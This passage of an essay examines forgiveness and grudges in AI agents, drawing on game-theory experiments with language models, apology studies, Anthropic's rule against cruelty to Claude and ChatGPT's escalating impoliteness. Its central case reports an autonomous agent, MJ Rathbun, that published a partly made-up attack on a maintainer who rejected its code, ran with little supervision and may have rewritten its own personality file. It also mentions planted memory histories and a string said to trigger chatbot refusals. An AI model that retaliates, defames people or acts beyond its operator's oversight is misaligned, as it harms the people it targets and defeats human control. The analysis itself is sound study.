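| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |

The content of the record evidently matters more than its length, but the invented rounds had to make up most of the list to raise cooperation much. With 40 invented rounds followed by 40 real ones, Gemma cooperated 10.6% of the time, hardly more than with no invented rounds. Recent defections seem to outweigh an older run of cooperation, at least when there are forty of them.

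The researchers call this sanitising the memory, but it falsifies the record rather than forgetting part of it. An agent that had forgotten the older rounds would be like the agents in the first column, which saw only two real rounds. All five models cooperated more with the invented history than with the two-round history, and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated nearly twice as much. Removing the defections can't explain the difference, because neither history included the older defections. The invented history also gave the agent false evidence that its partner had been reliable for 78 rounds.

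For the assistant whose user lied to it, the equivalent would be to replace the transcript with one in which the manager had approved the offer. The assistant would then treat the user well, but it would have nothing to forgive, because as far as it knew he had done nothing wrong. It would also have good reason to trust what he said about the next mailing. The researchers could have studied forgetting by filling the same space with neutral text.

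The researchers partly tested the reverse. In the Traveler's Dilemma, they compared an invented past in which both players always named 5 with one that also included rounds in which both named 2. The mix matched the proportion of high and low numbers in the models' own play. With two real rounds at the end of the history, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the purely good past and 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral went from 52.4% to 28.8%, while both Llama models cooperated almost every time in either case. Some agents, then, will treat a partner worse because of things that never happened, so a false entry in an agent's memory could lead it to treat an innocent user as badly as a guilty one.

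### Playing without written reasoning

In another version, the models had to give their move without first reasoning in writing. This sometimes made a large difference. With 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned and 100.0% when it didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets a model list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. This resembles the rumination that Blustein thinks a forgiver must stop.

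The comparison is weaker than that example suggests. The researchers' summary gives only the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation the most, but reasoning increased cooperation in other games. With 80 rounds visible in the Public Goods Game, Gemma contributed 53.0% of the time when it could reason and never when it couldn't. Llama-4-Scout also cooperated more with reasoning in the Traveler's Dilemma. Qwen's cooperation in that game fell from 85.2% to 8.0% with reasoning, one of the largest reported drops, but this lowered its payoff by less than one point a round because the copies were still naming 4.

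The data for three visible rounds may contain a mistake. With reasoning off, Gemma contributed 79.2% of the time when it saw three rounds and never when it saw one, two or five. Several other models' results also jump at three rounds, to roughly what they were with reasoning on.

The two copies of Llama never defected against each other, so neither had anything to forgive, and their 100.0% cooperation rate isn't evidence of forgiveness. To find out whether a model that doesn't reason is more forgiving, someone would have to defect against it.

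### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues think the models that kept cooperating did so because they reasoned about the future. To measure this, they compared how often the models used forward-looking terms, such as "long-term", "signal" and "reputation", with how often they used terms such as "risk", "exploit" and "pattern". When the models could see 80 past rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the total where cooperation had held up and 34% where it had not. But some of the forward-looking terms, such as "mutual benefit" and "win-win", describe cooperation itself, so cooperating models would tend to use them more whether or not they were thinking about the future. The other list contains "consistently", so when a copy of Llama-4-Scout observed that both players had consistently cooperated, this counted as dwelling on the past.

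A better test is to change how a model reasons and see whether its play changes. The researchers collected examples of reasoning from the Public Goods Game and had another language model grade them on foresight, coherence and how closely they referred to the game's history. They kept 1,843 examples and used most of them to train Mistral-7B, adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

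With 80 rounds visible, the retrained model contributed 99.9% of the time in the Public Goods Game, up from 50.3%. Cooperation also rose in three games it had not trained on, from 85.3% to 100.0% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100.0% in the Trust Game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma. Cooperation was less stable in the Traveler's Dilemma, where it still collapsed in between an eighth and a quarter of runs at some history lengths. The model's scores on ordinary tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming hardly changed.

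The training may have taught Mistral to look ahead, or only to cooperate. The researchers selected examples for their reasoning and not for the final move, but 98% of the selected examples ended in a contribution anyway, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves the second explanation open. The training transferred to other games, where the cooperative move has a different label, which suggests that the model didn't just memorise a particular answer. It could still have learned to favour whatever benefits everyone.

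The difference matters for forgiveness because the retrained model played only copies of itself, which also cooperated nearly every time. An agent that cooperated whatever its partner did would get the same score. Nobody tested the retrained Mistral against a partner like Carl, who skips his checks on purpose. If it never retaliates, it is closer to an agent told to put up with everything than to a forgiving one.

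### Models that mention defections and still cooperate

With 80 rounds of history visible, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-30B referred to defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning but still cooperated at a high rate. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral did not maintain high cooperation. Liu and colleagues conclude that a record of defection pushes the first three models toward defecting as much as it does the others, but that they override this by reasoning about the future.

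That would be close to forgiveness as Margalit describes it. But an agent can mention defection without remembering one. In seven of the ten combinations where cooperation held up, it never fell below 99.8% when two or more rounds were visible. Those agents had almost no defections to remember, so most of their mentions must have been about defections that might happen. Llama-4-Scout, for example, considered naming 4 instead of 5 but decided against it because it predicted that its partner would retaliate, which is prudence rather than forgiveness.

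Qwen's play in the Public Goods Game is better evidence. With 80 rounds visible, its copies contributed 97.9% of the time. Those rounds contain 240 moves by three players, so on average about five would have been defections. In round 81 of one game, a copy of Qwen wrote that one or two players had deviated in some rounds but that the players had mostly contributed, and it contributed again to keep this going. It described the past defections accurately and did not treat anyone worse because of them.

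This is the study's closest example of remembering without a grudge. It also resembles forgiveness as Lucy Allais describes it, because a full record let the agent see the few bad moves in the context of many good ones. Another copy of Qwen, which could see only two rounds, saw that Player 3 had defected and guessed that it might do so again, but contributed in the hope of encouraging it to cooperate. Both copies let the defection go, but the one with the longer memory had better grounds for doing so.

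There are several reasons not to call it forgiveness outright. The prompt told Qwen to maximise its points, and its written reasoning cited the benefits of continued cooperation, which Hieronymi would consider the wrong kind of reason. That reasoning didn't blame anyone. Qwen also had little to put up with, since there were only five lapses in 240 moves. And a model's written reasoning may not determine its move, so Qwen might have contributed for some other reason.

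Qwen did not let past defections go in the Traveler's Dilemma, and Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated reliably in three games, almost stopped cooperating in the Trust Game once it saw 80 rounds of history. Since neither model lets past defections go in every setting, a developer who had tested an agent in one setting would need to test it again in the next.

### Newer models and a planted defection

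All seven models were fairly small or no longer new in May 2026, and each played only copies of itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and made them play each other. Its six players included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The two studies are not fully independent, as Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer worked on both. The newer models defected almost every time when they had no history with their partner and no prospect of meeting again. When they played the same partner repeatedly, their average score was 59% of the way from the score for universal defection to the score for universal cooperation.

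In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it made no difference whether these models saw the last two, three or four rounds. Tewolde and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, who also found older models more forgiving than people. The result doesn't contradict the memory curse, because four rounds are too few to show what GPT-5.2 would do with 80. Most of the models in the longer study behaved much the same with two rounds visible as with three, and the large declines came with longer windows.

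The result was different when the models changed partners every round and saw a record of how the new partner had treated others. They cooperated more when the record was shorter, as the students in Beijing did. Models that also saw how their partner's previous partners had behaved cooperated less than those that saw only the partner's own history. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle a lot of history badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so punishment of bad conduct can't fully explain the result. An AI agent that deals with many strangers may not treat them more fairly when it has more information about each of them.

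None of these experiments isolates a single wrong. The defections in the longer study came from the copies themselves and varied in number and timing, so each agent had a different past to respond to. *From Apology to Action* (2026), an experiment on apologies between agents, has more control because it fixes the outcome of a round in advance and compares agents that see only that round with agents that also see the one before.

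*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a test with one planted defection. Two sellers each decide how much to produce, and the more they produce together, the lower the price. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75 units. In round 6, the experimenters had one seller produce 5.625, the most profitable response to a partner who sticks to 3.75. The other seller, a language-model agent, raised its output to 5. If both sellers produce 5, neither can earn more by changing its output alone. In round 7, the experimenters cut the first seller's output to 2.5, and the agent went straight back to 3.75.

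GPT-4 had refused to cooperate again with a partner that defected only once. This agent retaliated once and then stopped. But its partner, the first seller, had done more than GPT-4's partner to make up for the offence, because it gave up some of its own profit by producing 2.5 units. The paper calls this concession an apology, although the seller never acknowledged having done anything wrong.

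## An AI agent that attacked a software maintainer and then apologised

In the games of the last two sections, an agent could punish its partner only by defecting, but an agent with its own blog and web access can do more. In February 2026, one such agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and apologised soon afterwards.

The volunteer was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer and online accounts with little supervision. Its operator, who has stayed anonymous, had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software.

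### The rejection, the attack and the apology

On Tuesday 10 February, Shambaugh closed the agent's request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib. He cited a requirement that contributions come from people, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). He had also reserved the task for beginners. In his series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing and testing it than the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

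Early the next day, the agent published an attack of about 1,100 words. It claimed that Shambaugh had felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom", according to a copy of his account in the AI Incident Database. The agent also belittled his contributions to matplotlib and made up some of its factual claims. It then linked to the attack in the discussion of its rejected code, where it wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder". Willison (2026) quotes this comment in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

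The agent apologised within about two days of publishing the attack, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh used public data to reconstruct the agent's activity and found that it had published the attack eight hours into a continuous 59-hour stretch, which also included the apology. The agent wrote that it was "de-escalating and apologizing" and would "do better about reading project policies before contributing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

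The promise about project policies would help prevent another unwelcome submission, but not another attack on whoever rejected it. By Hieronymi's standard, the apology only partly took back the attack, because the accusation was still online under the same author's name.

### What the agent's files contained

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward and published the agent's SOUL.md, the text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. Shambaugh reproduces it in full. The file opens by describing the agent as "a scientific programming God". Later lines include "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", along with one rule of restraint, "Don't be an asshole."

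A section on continuity begins, "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files _are_ your memory." It then instructs the agent to read and update the files. MJ Rathbun therefore depended on stored text for its past, much like the assistant whose user lied to it, but it could also rewrite the file that described its character. The published version doesn't mention Shambaugh or instruct the agent to retaliate. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to get around a model's safety training and make it misbehave.

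The operator described supervising the agent very loosely. Most of their messages to it were five to ten words long, and when it reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. (Their statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" seems to be missing.) When the agent reported that its post had been badly received, they told it to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack and have not explained why.

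Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He points out that the agent worked at regular intervals day and night, and researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have. This is good evidence that software wrote the attack, but weaker evidence that nobody had asked for it. As Willison notes, it is easy to prompt an agent to do this sort of thing while staying in full control.

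Even if nobody ordered the attack, the source of the agent's combative character is unclear. Some lines of SOUL.md contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like a model's writing. The operator does not know when "Don't stand down" entered the file. The operator may have written a belligerent character and neglected to monitor it, or the agent may have become belligerent by editing its own description.

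### Whether the agent held a grudge

The agent could hold a grudge against Shambaugh only if he had wronged it, or if it at least treated the rejection as a wrong. Shambaugh was applying his project's rule, so he doesn't seem to have wronged the agent, but in its attack the agent presented the rejection as prejudice. A grudge would also require the agent to keep treating him worse because of it. Shambaugh reports no further attacks. The agent apologised and went back to submitting code to other projects.

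The evidence therefore fits a single retaliation better than a grudge. The retaliation was far out of proportion to the offence, but a grudge has to last. The instruction not to stand down did last, but it applied to everyone who opposed the agent, so it was more like a general tendency to be combative than a grudge against the maintainer.

The evidence is thin, though, because the agent did not last long enough for a proper test. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that by 21 February the agent's profile contained a statement that it would "cease all activity indefinitely". Outsiders cannot tell whether its other files contained a note about Shambaugh. A single line would have been enough to sustain a grudge, just as one remembered defection is enough for grim trigger.

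It is also hard to credit the agent with letting the matter go. In a later comment quoted by Shambaugh, it mentioned guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and not waste tokens (the units of text that operators pay for) on arguing. If the guidance came from the operator, the agent may have stopped because the operator told it to. But the agent claimed to have deployed itself and given itself this guidance, so the comment is not reliable evidence.

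### A record that other agents can read

The attack can continue to harm Shambaugh even if no agent holds a grudge against him. Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. He worried about how another agent searching the web would interpret the attack.

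Suppose an employer uses an agent to look into job applicants, and it searches for the maintainer's name. It might retrieve the attack without his reply, or without the apology, which is on a separate page. Having an exact record of the attack doesn't make the claims in it any more accurate. Nobody has wronged the employer's agent, so it has nothing to forgive, but it could still mark him down for prejudice he never showed.

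Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his situation, but their safety filters often ended the conversation at once. He took this for self-regulation by the AI companies. His readers suggested instead that people had filled the agent's pages with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. If they were right, the string triggered the refusals, and they had nothing to do with Shambaugh himself.

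The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed to Shambaugh sentences an AI tool had made up, including a warning that inaccurate content can "become part of a persistent public record". Ars Technica admitted the error and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh considers this an example of trust working as it should, because readers knew whom to blame and how to press the site to earn back its credibility. In Walker's terms, Ars Technica had begun moral repair. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, had no reputation to protect, and nobody could trace it to a person who did.

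The agent could have done more with the record it controlled. It could have taken the attack down, or put the apology at the top of the same page so that any person or program that found the page would see both.

Shambaugh wanted the record kept, but he chose not to use all of it against the operator. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub, the site that hosted its code, not to delete the agent's account. He had also found some clues to the operator's location, which he declined to publish because he did not want a witch hunt.

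### Why an apology has to cost something

A person who apologises feels some embarrassment and may lose money if the apology admits liability, whereas an agent can produce an apology for a fraction of a cent. *From Apology to Action* cites earlier work in which language models apologised superficially to satisfy a user without changing anything else. It also cites evolutionary models of repeated cooperation, in which strategies that score well become more common. In these models, including one that Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues published in 2015, apology and forgiveness can help partners restore an agreement that has broken down.

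Ann and Ben's Friday checks help explain why it matters how much someone gives up when they apologise. They get 3 points each when both check, and when only Ann skips, she gets 5 and he gets 0. Suppose Ben now forgives Ann and cooperates the next week if she apologises and hands over some of her points, but retaliates if she doesn't.

If Ann loses 1 point for each apology, she can skip every check, apologise every week and still get 4 points a week, more than the 3 she would get by doing her work. If Ben keeps forgiving her, he gets 1 point a week, no more than if neither of them ever checked anything. If she loses nothing by apologising, he gets nothing.

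Ann gains 2 points by skipping a check, so she has to give up more than 2 when she apologises to make deliberate defection a losing plan. Ben loses 3 points when she skips one, so giving him 3 makes up his whole loss. If he asks for more, Ann may prefer to say nothing and lose 3 points to one retaliation. The apology should therefore require her to give him more than 2 points but no more than 3.

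With a payment of this size, an honest mistake does little damage. The pair loses 1 point in the week of the mistake, getting 5 between them instead of 6, and then cooperation resumes. The payment doesn't change their total, since it only moves points from Ann to Ben. Under contrite tit-for-tat, in which Ann accepts a retaliation instead of paying, they lose 2. With the payment, Ben also doesn't need to know whether she missed the check on purpose.

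In this arithmetic, the cost is a deterrent. It can also be a signal, because it distinguishes people who value the relationship from people who would rather keep the money. A 2009 study by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, also cited in *From Apology to Action*, found that people regard costlier apologies as more sincere. A cost does not necessarily have either effect with language models. If a model pays because its training data contains many gracious apologies, the payment does not show that it will behave better next time.

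### What four models did after apologising

*From Apology to Action*, published in November 2026, tested what current models do after they apologise. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Points were penalties, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10.

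The researchers told both copies how a round had just ended, for instance with one defecting and the other cooperating, though the models had not actually played it. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. After seeing the other's message and reason, each chose its next move, and the game ended.

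Because this past was supplied, a copy that apologised had never done what it apologised for, so on L'Hote's view the other copy had nothing to forgive. The experiment can therefore test at most functional forgiveness.

The researchers collected 8,640 game records. In 8,160 of them, apologising carried no penalty, and most of these also included an earlier round, along with who had apologised after it. In the other 480, a copy that apologised could take over some of the other copy's penalty points.

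GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had supposedly defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral apologised readily even after the other copy had exploited it. When there was no earlier round, it apologised after every one-sided defection, whether it had defected or been exploited. Claude apologised somewhat more often as the wrongdoer than as the victim, but its apologies also depended on the earlier round. When it alone had defected, it apologised in about 70% of games if both copies had apologised in the earlier round, and in 23% if only it had. A person might also hesitate to apologise again after getting no apology in return.

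The table covers apologies for a one-sided defection. It shows the proportion of games in which each copy cooperated in the next round, first when apologies were free and then when the wrongdoer chose to pay for one.

| Model | Wrongdoer, free apology | Victim, free apology | Apologies with payment | Wrongdoer, after paying | Victim, after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
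| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

After GPT-5.5 or Gemini paid, both copies cooperated every time. Both cooperated in only 3 of 14 games after Claude paid, and in 1 of 30 after Mistral paid. Mistral was the only model that also paid after both copies defected, which led to mutual cooperation in 8 of 30 games.

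Gemini provides the best evidence that paying helps. In the 22 games in which it apologised for a one-sided defection without paying, it always cooperated next, but its victim did so only four times. In the eight games in which it paid, the victim always cooperated. Claude's results point the other way, with mutual cooperation in 9 of 16 games when it did not pay. GPT-5.5 failed to pay only once, so there is almost nothing to compare. The models chose for themselves when to pay, so, as the researchers acknowledge, these results don't establish that the payment made the difference.

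In the standard version of the game, a lone defector saves 2 points and the victim loses 8. A payment above 2 would remove the defector's profit, but fully compensating the victim would take 8. Average payments ranged from 3.5 points for Mistral to 5.0 for Gemini. These averages include two other versions of the game with different penalties. A 5-point payment splits the penalty equally, and Gemini gave that reason in one of its messages. But the transferred points had no further effect, since the game ended after the next move. The researchers recorded how the models responded when offered a costly apology, but no model actually lost anything by making one.

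When payment was possible, Mistral defected after being exploited in 59 of 60 games, Gemini in 39, Claude in 28 and GPT-5.5 in 2, counting games in which either copy was the victim. The same apology might therefore have very different effects on different models. Each model played only a copy of itself, so it is unknown how GPT-5.5 would respond to an apology from Mistral.

Some of the defections may have been mistakes. The game labelled defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", but some of Claude's messages proposed that both copies cooperate by choosing Option A. In one game, Claude apologised, gave up 2 points, recommended Option A to both and then chose it. A victim might reasonably call this a broken promise, though Claude did what it had said it would do. Mistral did something similar after being exploited. It said it wanted to rebuild trust, encouraged both copies to choose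 Option A and then defected in all 30 games. The researchers can't tell whether this was a misreading, an inconsistency or a strategy.

The reasons the models gave were no better guide to their behaviour. When the wrongdoer said it wanted to repair trust after a one-sided defection, and an earlier round was on record, about 74% of Claude's games ended in mutual cooperation, compared with about 23% of Mistral's.

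This suggests that a victim with exact records might note what a wrongdoer did after each apology and, after enough cases, estimate how well that wrongdoer's apologies predict cooperation. When apologies were free and both copies had defected, Claude cooperated in 79% of games after apologising and 51% after not apologising. An apology from Claude in that situation is therefore a modest reason to expect cooperation. Mistral cooperated in 49% of games after apologising and 94% after not apologising, so its apology is a reason for caution, which a victim who remembered only the friendly words would miss.

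The method only works if the partner stays the same, though, and MJ Rathbun's operator had switched the agent between several models from different companies. One model may have written the attack and another the apology. A victim who had worked out how much to trust the agent's apologies might have to start again after the next switch.

### Whether anyone can forgive an AI agent

Even if MJ Rathbun had apologised fully, taken down the attack and never done anything like it again, Shambaugh could forgive it only if it was the kind of thing that can be forgiven. You can't forgive a branch for falling and breaking your window, though you can be sorry or even angry that it did.

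In *Normative Requisites of Forgiveness and AI Agency* (2026), the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji takes up the question for AI agents, beginning with a dispute about people. One view is that a victim can forgive an offender only if the offender really did wrong and was to blame. Haji defends the view that what matters is a belief that the offender did wrong and was to blame, even if the belief is false.

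Haji argues for this with examples in the style of Harry Frankfurt, in which someone acts for their own reasons but could not have done otherwise. For example, a man decides to slander a colleague, but a hidden device would have made him do it if he had hesitated. If an act is wrong only when the person could have avoided it, the slander was not strictly wrong. Yet his colleague could surely forgive him for it. Determinism is the view that earlier events fix everything anyone does. Haji thinks that if it is true, forgiveness is still in difficulty on the view based on belief, because determinism threatens the idea that anybody does wrong at all.

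For machines, it matters a good deal whose belief counts. If the victim's belief is enough, Shambaugh could forgive MJ Rathbun as long as he believed it was to blame, even if there was nobody there to blame. If the offender must believe that it did wrong, its apology becomes important but rather weak evidence, because a language model can write an apology without believing anything. Mistral, for example, apologised after being exploited, though it had done nothing wrong.

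Haji sets out, as a starting point for further inquiry, the conditions an AI agent would have to meet to be capable of wrongdoing and open to blame. One could reply that agents such as MJ Rathbun plainly don't meet them. Shambaugh describes the agent as "unburdened by an inner voice telling it right from wrong". If that is literally true, the agent did not understand what it was doing, and most people would treat that as an excuse. Of Hieronymi's three judgements, this would undermine the one that the wrongdoer belongs to the moral community and that one may expect better of it. There would then be nothing to forgive, though there would be much to repair and a strong case for switching the agent off.

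The agent gave its own excuse in the comment about its guidance, writing "I can only operate within the parameters I was given." This is hard to reconcile with its apology, since an agent that could not help what it did has less to apologise for. The excuse would also apply to people, who act within limits set by their genes and upbringing, and most of us don't think those limits rule out blaming or forgiving them. A better argument against blaming the agent would have to identify something that people have and it lacks, such as an understanding of why it is wrong to spread falsehoods about someone.

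The operator's responsibility also doesn't show that the agent is blameless, since more than one party can be to blame for the same harm. But the operator is certainly someone Shambaugh could forgive. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator wrote to him, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize". The "if" leaves open whether there was any harm, even though Shambaugh had spent a week describing it. He calls the apology half-hearted.

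What the operator has to apologise for depends on facts that nobody else can check. If the agent acted alone, the operator is at fault for setting up an aggressive agent, or letting it become one, and then leaving it unsupervised. If the operator ordered the attack, they defamed Shambaugh and have since lied about it. L'Hote asks how much a victim must know about a wrong to forgive it, and Shambaugh may not know enough. He has the exact text of the attack, and he asked for the history of SOUL.md, which might have shown who wrote the line about not standing down. According to Slashdot, the operator instead chose to delete the agent's virtual machine and server. That may have destroyed the only records that could have shown Shambaugh whom he would be forgiving and for what.

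## Chatbots and the users who abuse them

The AI agent MJ Rathbun harmed a person. It is much less clear whether a person can wrong an AI system, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now has a rule that allows for the possibility. On 8 October 2026 it announced that users must not be cruel to Claude, and the rule took effect on 12 November. A user who breaks the rule leaves a complete transcript of what he did, which raises the question of who could hold the cruelty against him and who, if anyone, could forgive him.

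### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This is the last item in a list of cruel, abusive and psychologically harmful conduct, and almost all the others protect people, for example from harassment or encouragement to self-harm. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company says it will apply the rule only in extreme cases, when a user is repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Users may still get frustrated with Claude, argue with it, write dark fiction and run tests on it. CBS News asked what would count as abusive or cruel and got no immediate reply.

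Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's ability to end conversations "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism" for the rule. Under the usage policy, the company may also warn people it suspects of a violation, or limit, suspend or terminate their access, and a banned user may not return through another account. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans ‘needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic will ban people for cruelty. The company has not published any figures on how often Claude ends a conversation, according to Goa's (2026) *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*.

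In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that Claude should use it only as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Claude should not end a conversation if the user may be about to harm themselves or someone else. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it, but can continue other conversations or start a new one immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there in a new branch.

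Suppose a man abuses Claude for twenty messages and Claude ends the conversation. If he opens a new chat and asks for help with his tax return, Claude will probably help, because its context window contains no record of the abuse. Giving someone a second chance requires knowing about the past wrong, so Claude isn't really giving him one. He could also edit his first message in the old chat, which would create a new branch without the abuse. Liu and colleagues similarly gave their game-playing models invented histories that left out the older defections.

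Or he could edit only the twentieth message, replacing it with an apology. Claude would then read nineteen cruel messages followed by "I'm sorry". This is the only way he can apologise to a Claude that can see the abuse, unless he pastes the old transcript into a new chat. Anthropic allows editing so that users don't lose long conversations that matter to them, not so that they can apologise. The original conversation stays closed, so he cannot add an apology to it.

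### Who keeps the record

The model itself retains nothing of a conversation after it ends, but some chatbots store notes about each user and add them to later conversations. A note that "this user enjoys being cruel" could make those conversations go worse for that user, though users can generally delete such notes.

Anthropic has its own copy of the conversation. If the man deletes the conversation, it disappears from his history at once and from Anthropic's systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How can I delete or rename a conversation*. An unsigned timeline, AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS changes 2025*, gives a period of five years for data that the company uses in training. Either way, the man can start deleting the transcript of what he did, and Claude cannot stop him. People who mistreat other people rarely have such power over their victims' memories.

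Anthropic is therefore in a better position than Claude to hold a grudge. If it suspended the man's account for a month and then slowed his service for years, long after he had stopped being cruel to anything, it would be treating him worse than protection requires. The company could also pardon him, since it can find out what he did and let him back in anyway. Under the usage policy, Claude has no say in that decision. Anthropic does sometimes act on what its users write. Protos, in an article very hostile to the company, cites a report in The Verge that Anthropic passed a customer's messages to the police in September 2026.

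### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

Within a single long conversation, the model receives earlier abuse again with each new message because the software resends the whole transcript. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, tested how ChatGPT responds as hostility builds up this way.

The two linguists had previously proposed that people feel a pressure, mainly a moral one, to match the politeness or rudeness of whoever they are talking to. They describe this as a kind of bookkeeping, in which a polite request earns a credit and an insult creates a debit that an equally rude reply can balance. In Warmke's model of forgiveness, the victim cancels what the offender owes her, whereas someone who shouts back is collecting the debt. Tantucci and Culpeper recognise that some people refuse to answer an insult in kind, but they think such a refusal means something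 only because others expect retaliation.

Researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0 five filmed arguments over parking spaces, one turn at a time, along with the information the people arguing had at that point. Euronews (2026) reports that they asked ChatGPT for the most plausible response to the latest message. They compared its responses with what the people had actually said.

ChatGPT became more hostile as the quarrels went on. It eventually produced insults, profanity and threats, including a threat to scratch someone's car with a key. But it tended to avoid outright insults and to be rude by implication, which can include sarcasm such as thanking someone for ruining your day. Tantucci and Culpeper think ChatGPT behaves this way because developers train it both to avoid rudeness and to imitate human conversation, in which people answer rudeness with rudeness. They think the hostility that builds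 up in the system's "working memory", meaning the conversation so far, can override its safeguards.

The researchers' own university went further in *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, where Lancaster University announces that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". Neither "learn" nor "revenge" seems right. A quarrel doesn't change a model's weights, so ChatGPT is no ruder when the next user starts a conversation. Nobody had insulted ChatGPT, either. It was supplying lines for a person in a row about a parking space, and an actor who shouts threats on stage is not taking revenge. The paper itself, *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, is more careful and includes a note that its human-sounding descriptions of ChatGPT are not meant to attribute agency to it.

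The design also gave ChatGPT no opportunity to calm anyone down. The quarrels were already over, so however conciliatory its reply was, the next line was whatever the other person had shouted on the day. And in an argument that keeps getting worse, the latest message is often the rudest so far, which makes it harder to tell how much ChatGPT was responding to the accumulated record and how much to the last line. (ChatGPT had also reached version 5 by the time the researchers wrote the paper.)

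Tantucci and Culpeper mention an earlier study that is probably closer to a user abusing a chatbot. In 2025, Quan and Chen gave ChatGPT 4.0 artificially rude prompts, and it engaged less than usual but was not clearly rude. A user would have got short answers rather than threats. Curt answers can still express a grudge if they carry over into unrelated work.

A system can write a convincing insult and still be poor at judging one. Uppsala University's *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?* (2026) reports that Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre, two other linguists The Guardian quoted on ChatGPT's abusive language, have worked on whether the chatbot can recognise impoliteness. Recognising it matters for forgiveness because blame often depends on what the offender intended. Strachan and colleagues (2024), cited by Tantucci and Culpeper, found that ChatGPT 4 had become much better at seeing that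 a remark might offend someone. But it did poorly at detecting unintended insults, apparently because it avoided strong claims about what the speaker meant. Such a model could recognise that a remark was offensive but be unable to tell whether the speaker needed to be forgiven or only excused.

### Reading the same insult again

A model's response to an insult does not fade over time as a person's does, because the same weights and the same text always give the same probabilities for what comes next. The reply can still vary, because the software normally chooses at random among the likely continuations. A user who gets a curt reply and asks for another attempt may get a friendly one. This change does not indicate forgiveness, since both replies were possible from the start.

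The model's disposition can change only if somebody adds something to the context or changes the weights. Added text can make a large difference even though the insult remains. The user might apologise or send thirty considerate messages, the developer might insert an instruction to be cheerful, or the software might retrieve the model's earlier note that it considered the matter closed. The instruction would be another version of Hieronymi's pill, whereas the apology could give the model a reason to forgive.

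One could test whether a model responds to an apology itself or only to its pleasant tone. One copy of the transcript with nineteen cruel messages would end with a sincere apology, and a second would end with an equally long, friendly remark about the weather. If the model becomes just as warm in both cases, it is responding only to the tone. In a third copy, the user would apologize and then admit that the apology was a joke. A model that responds to reasons should then become wary again.

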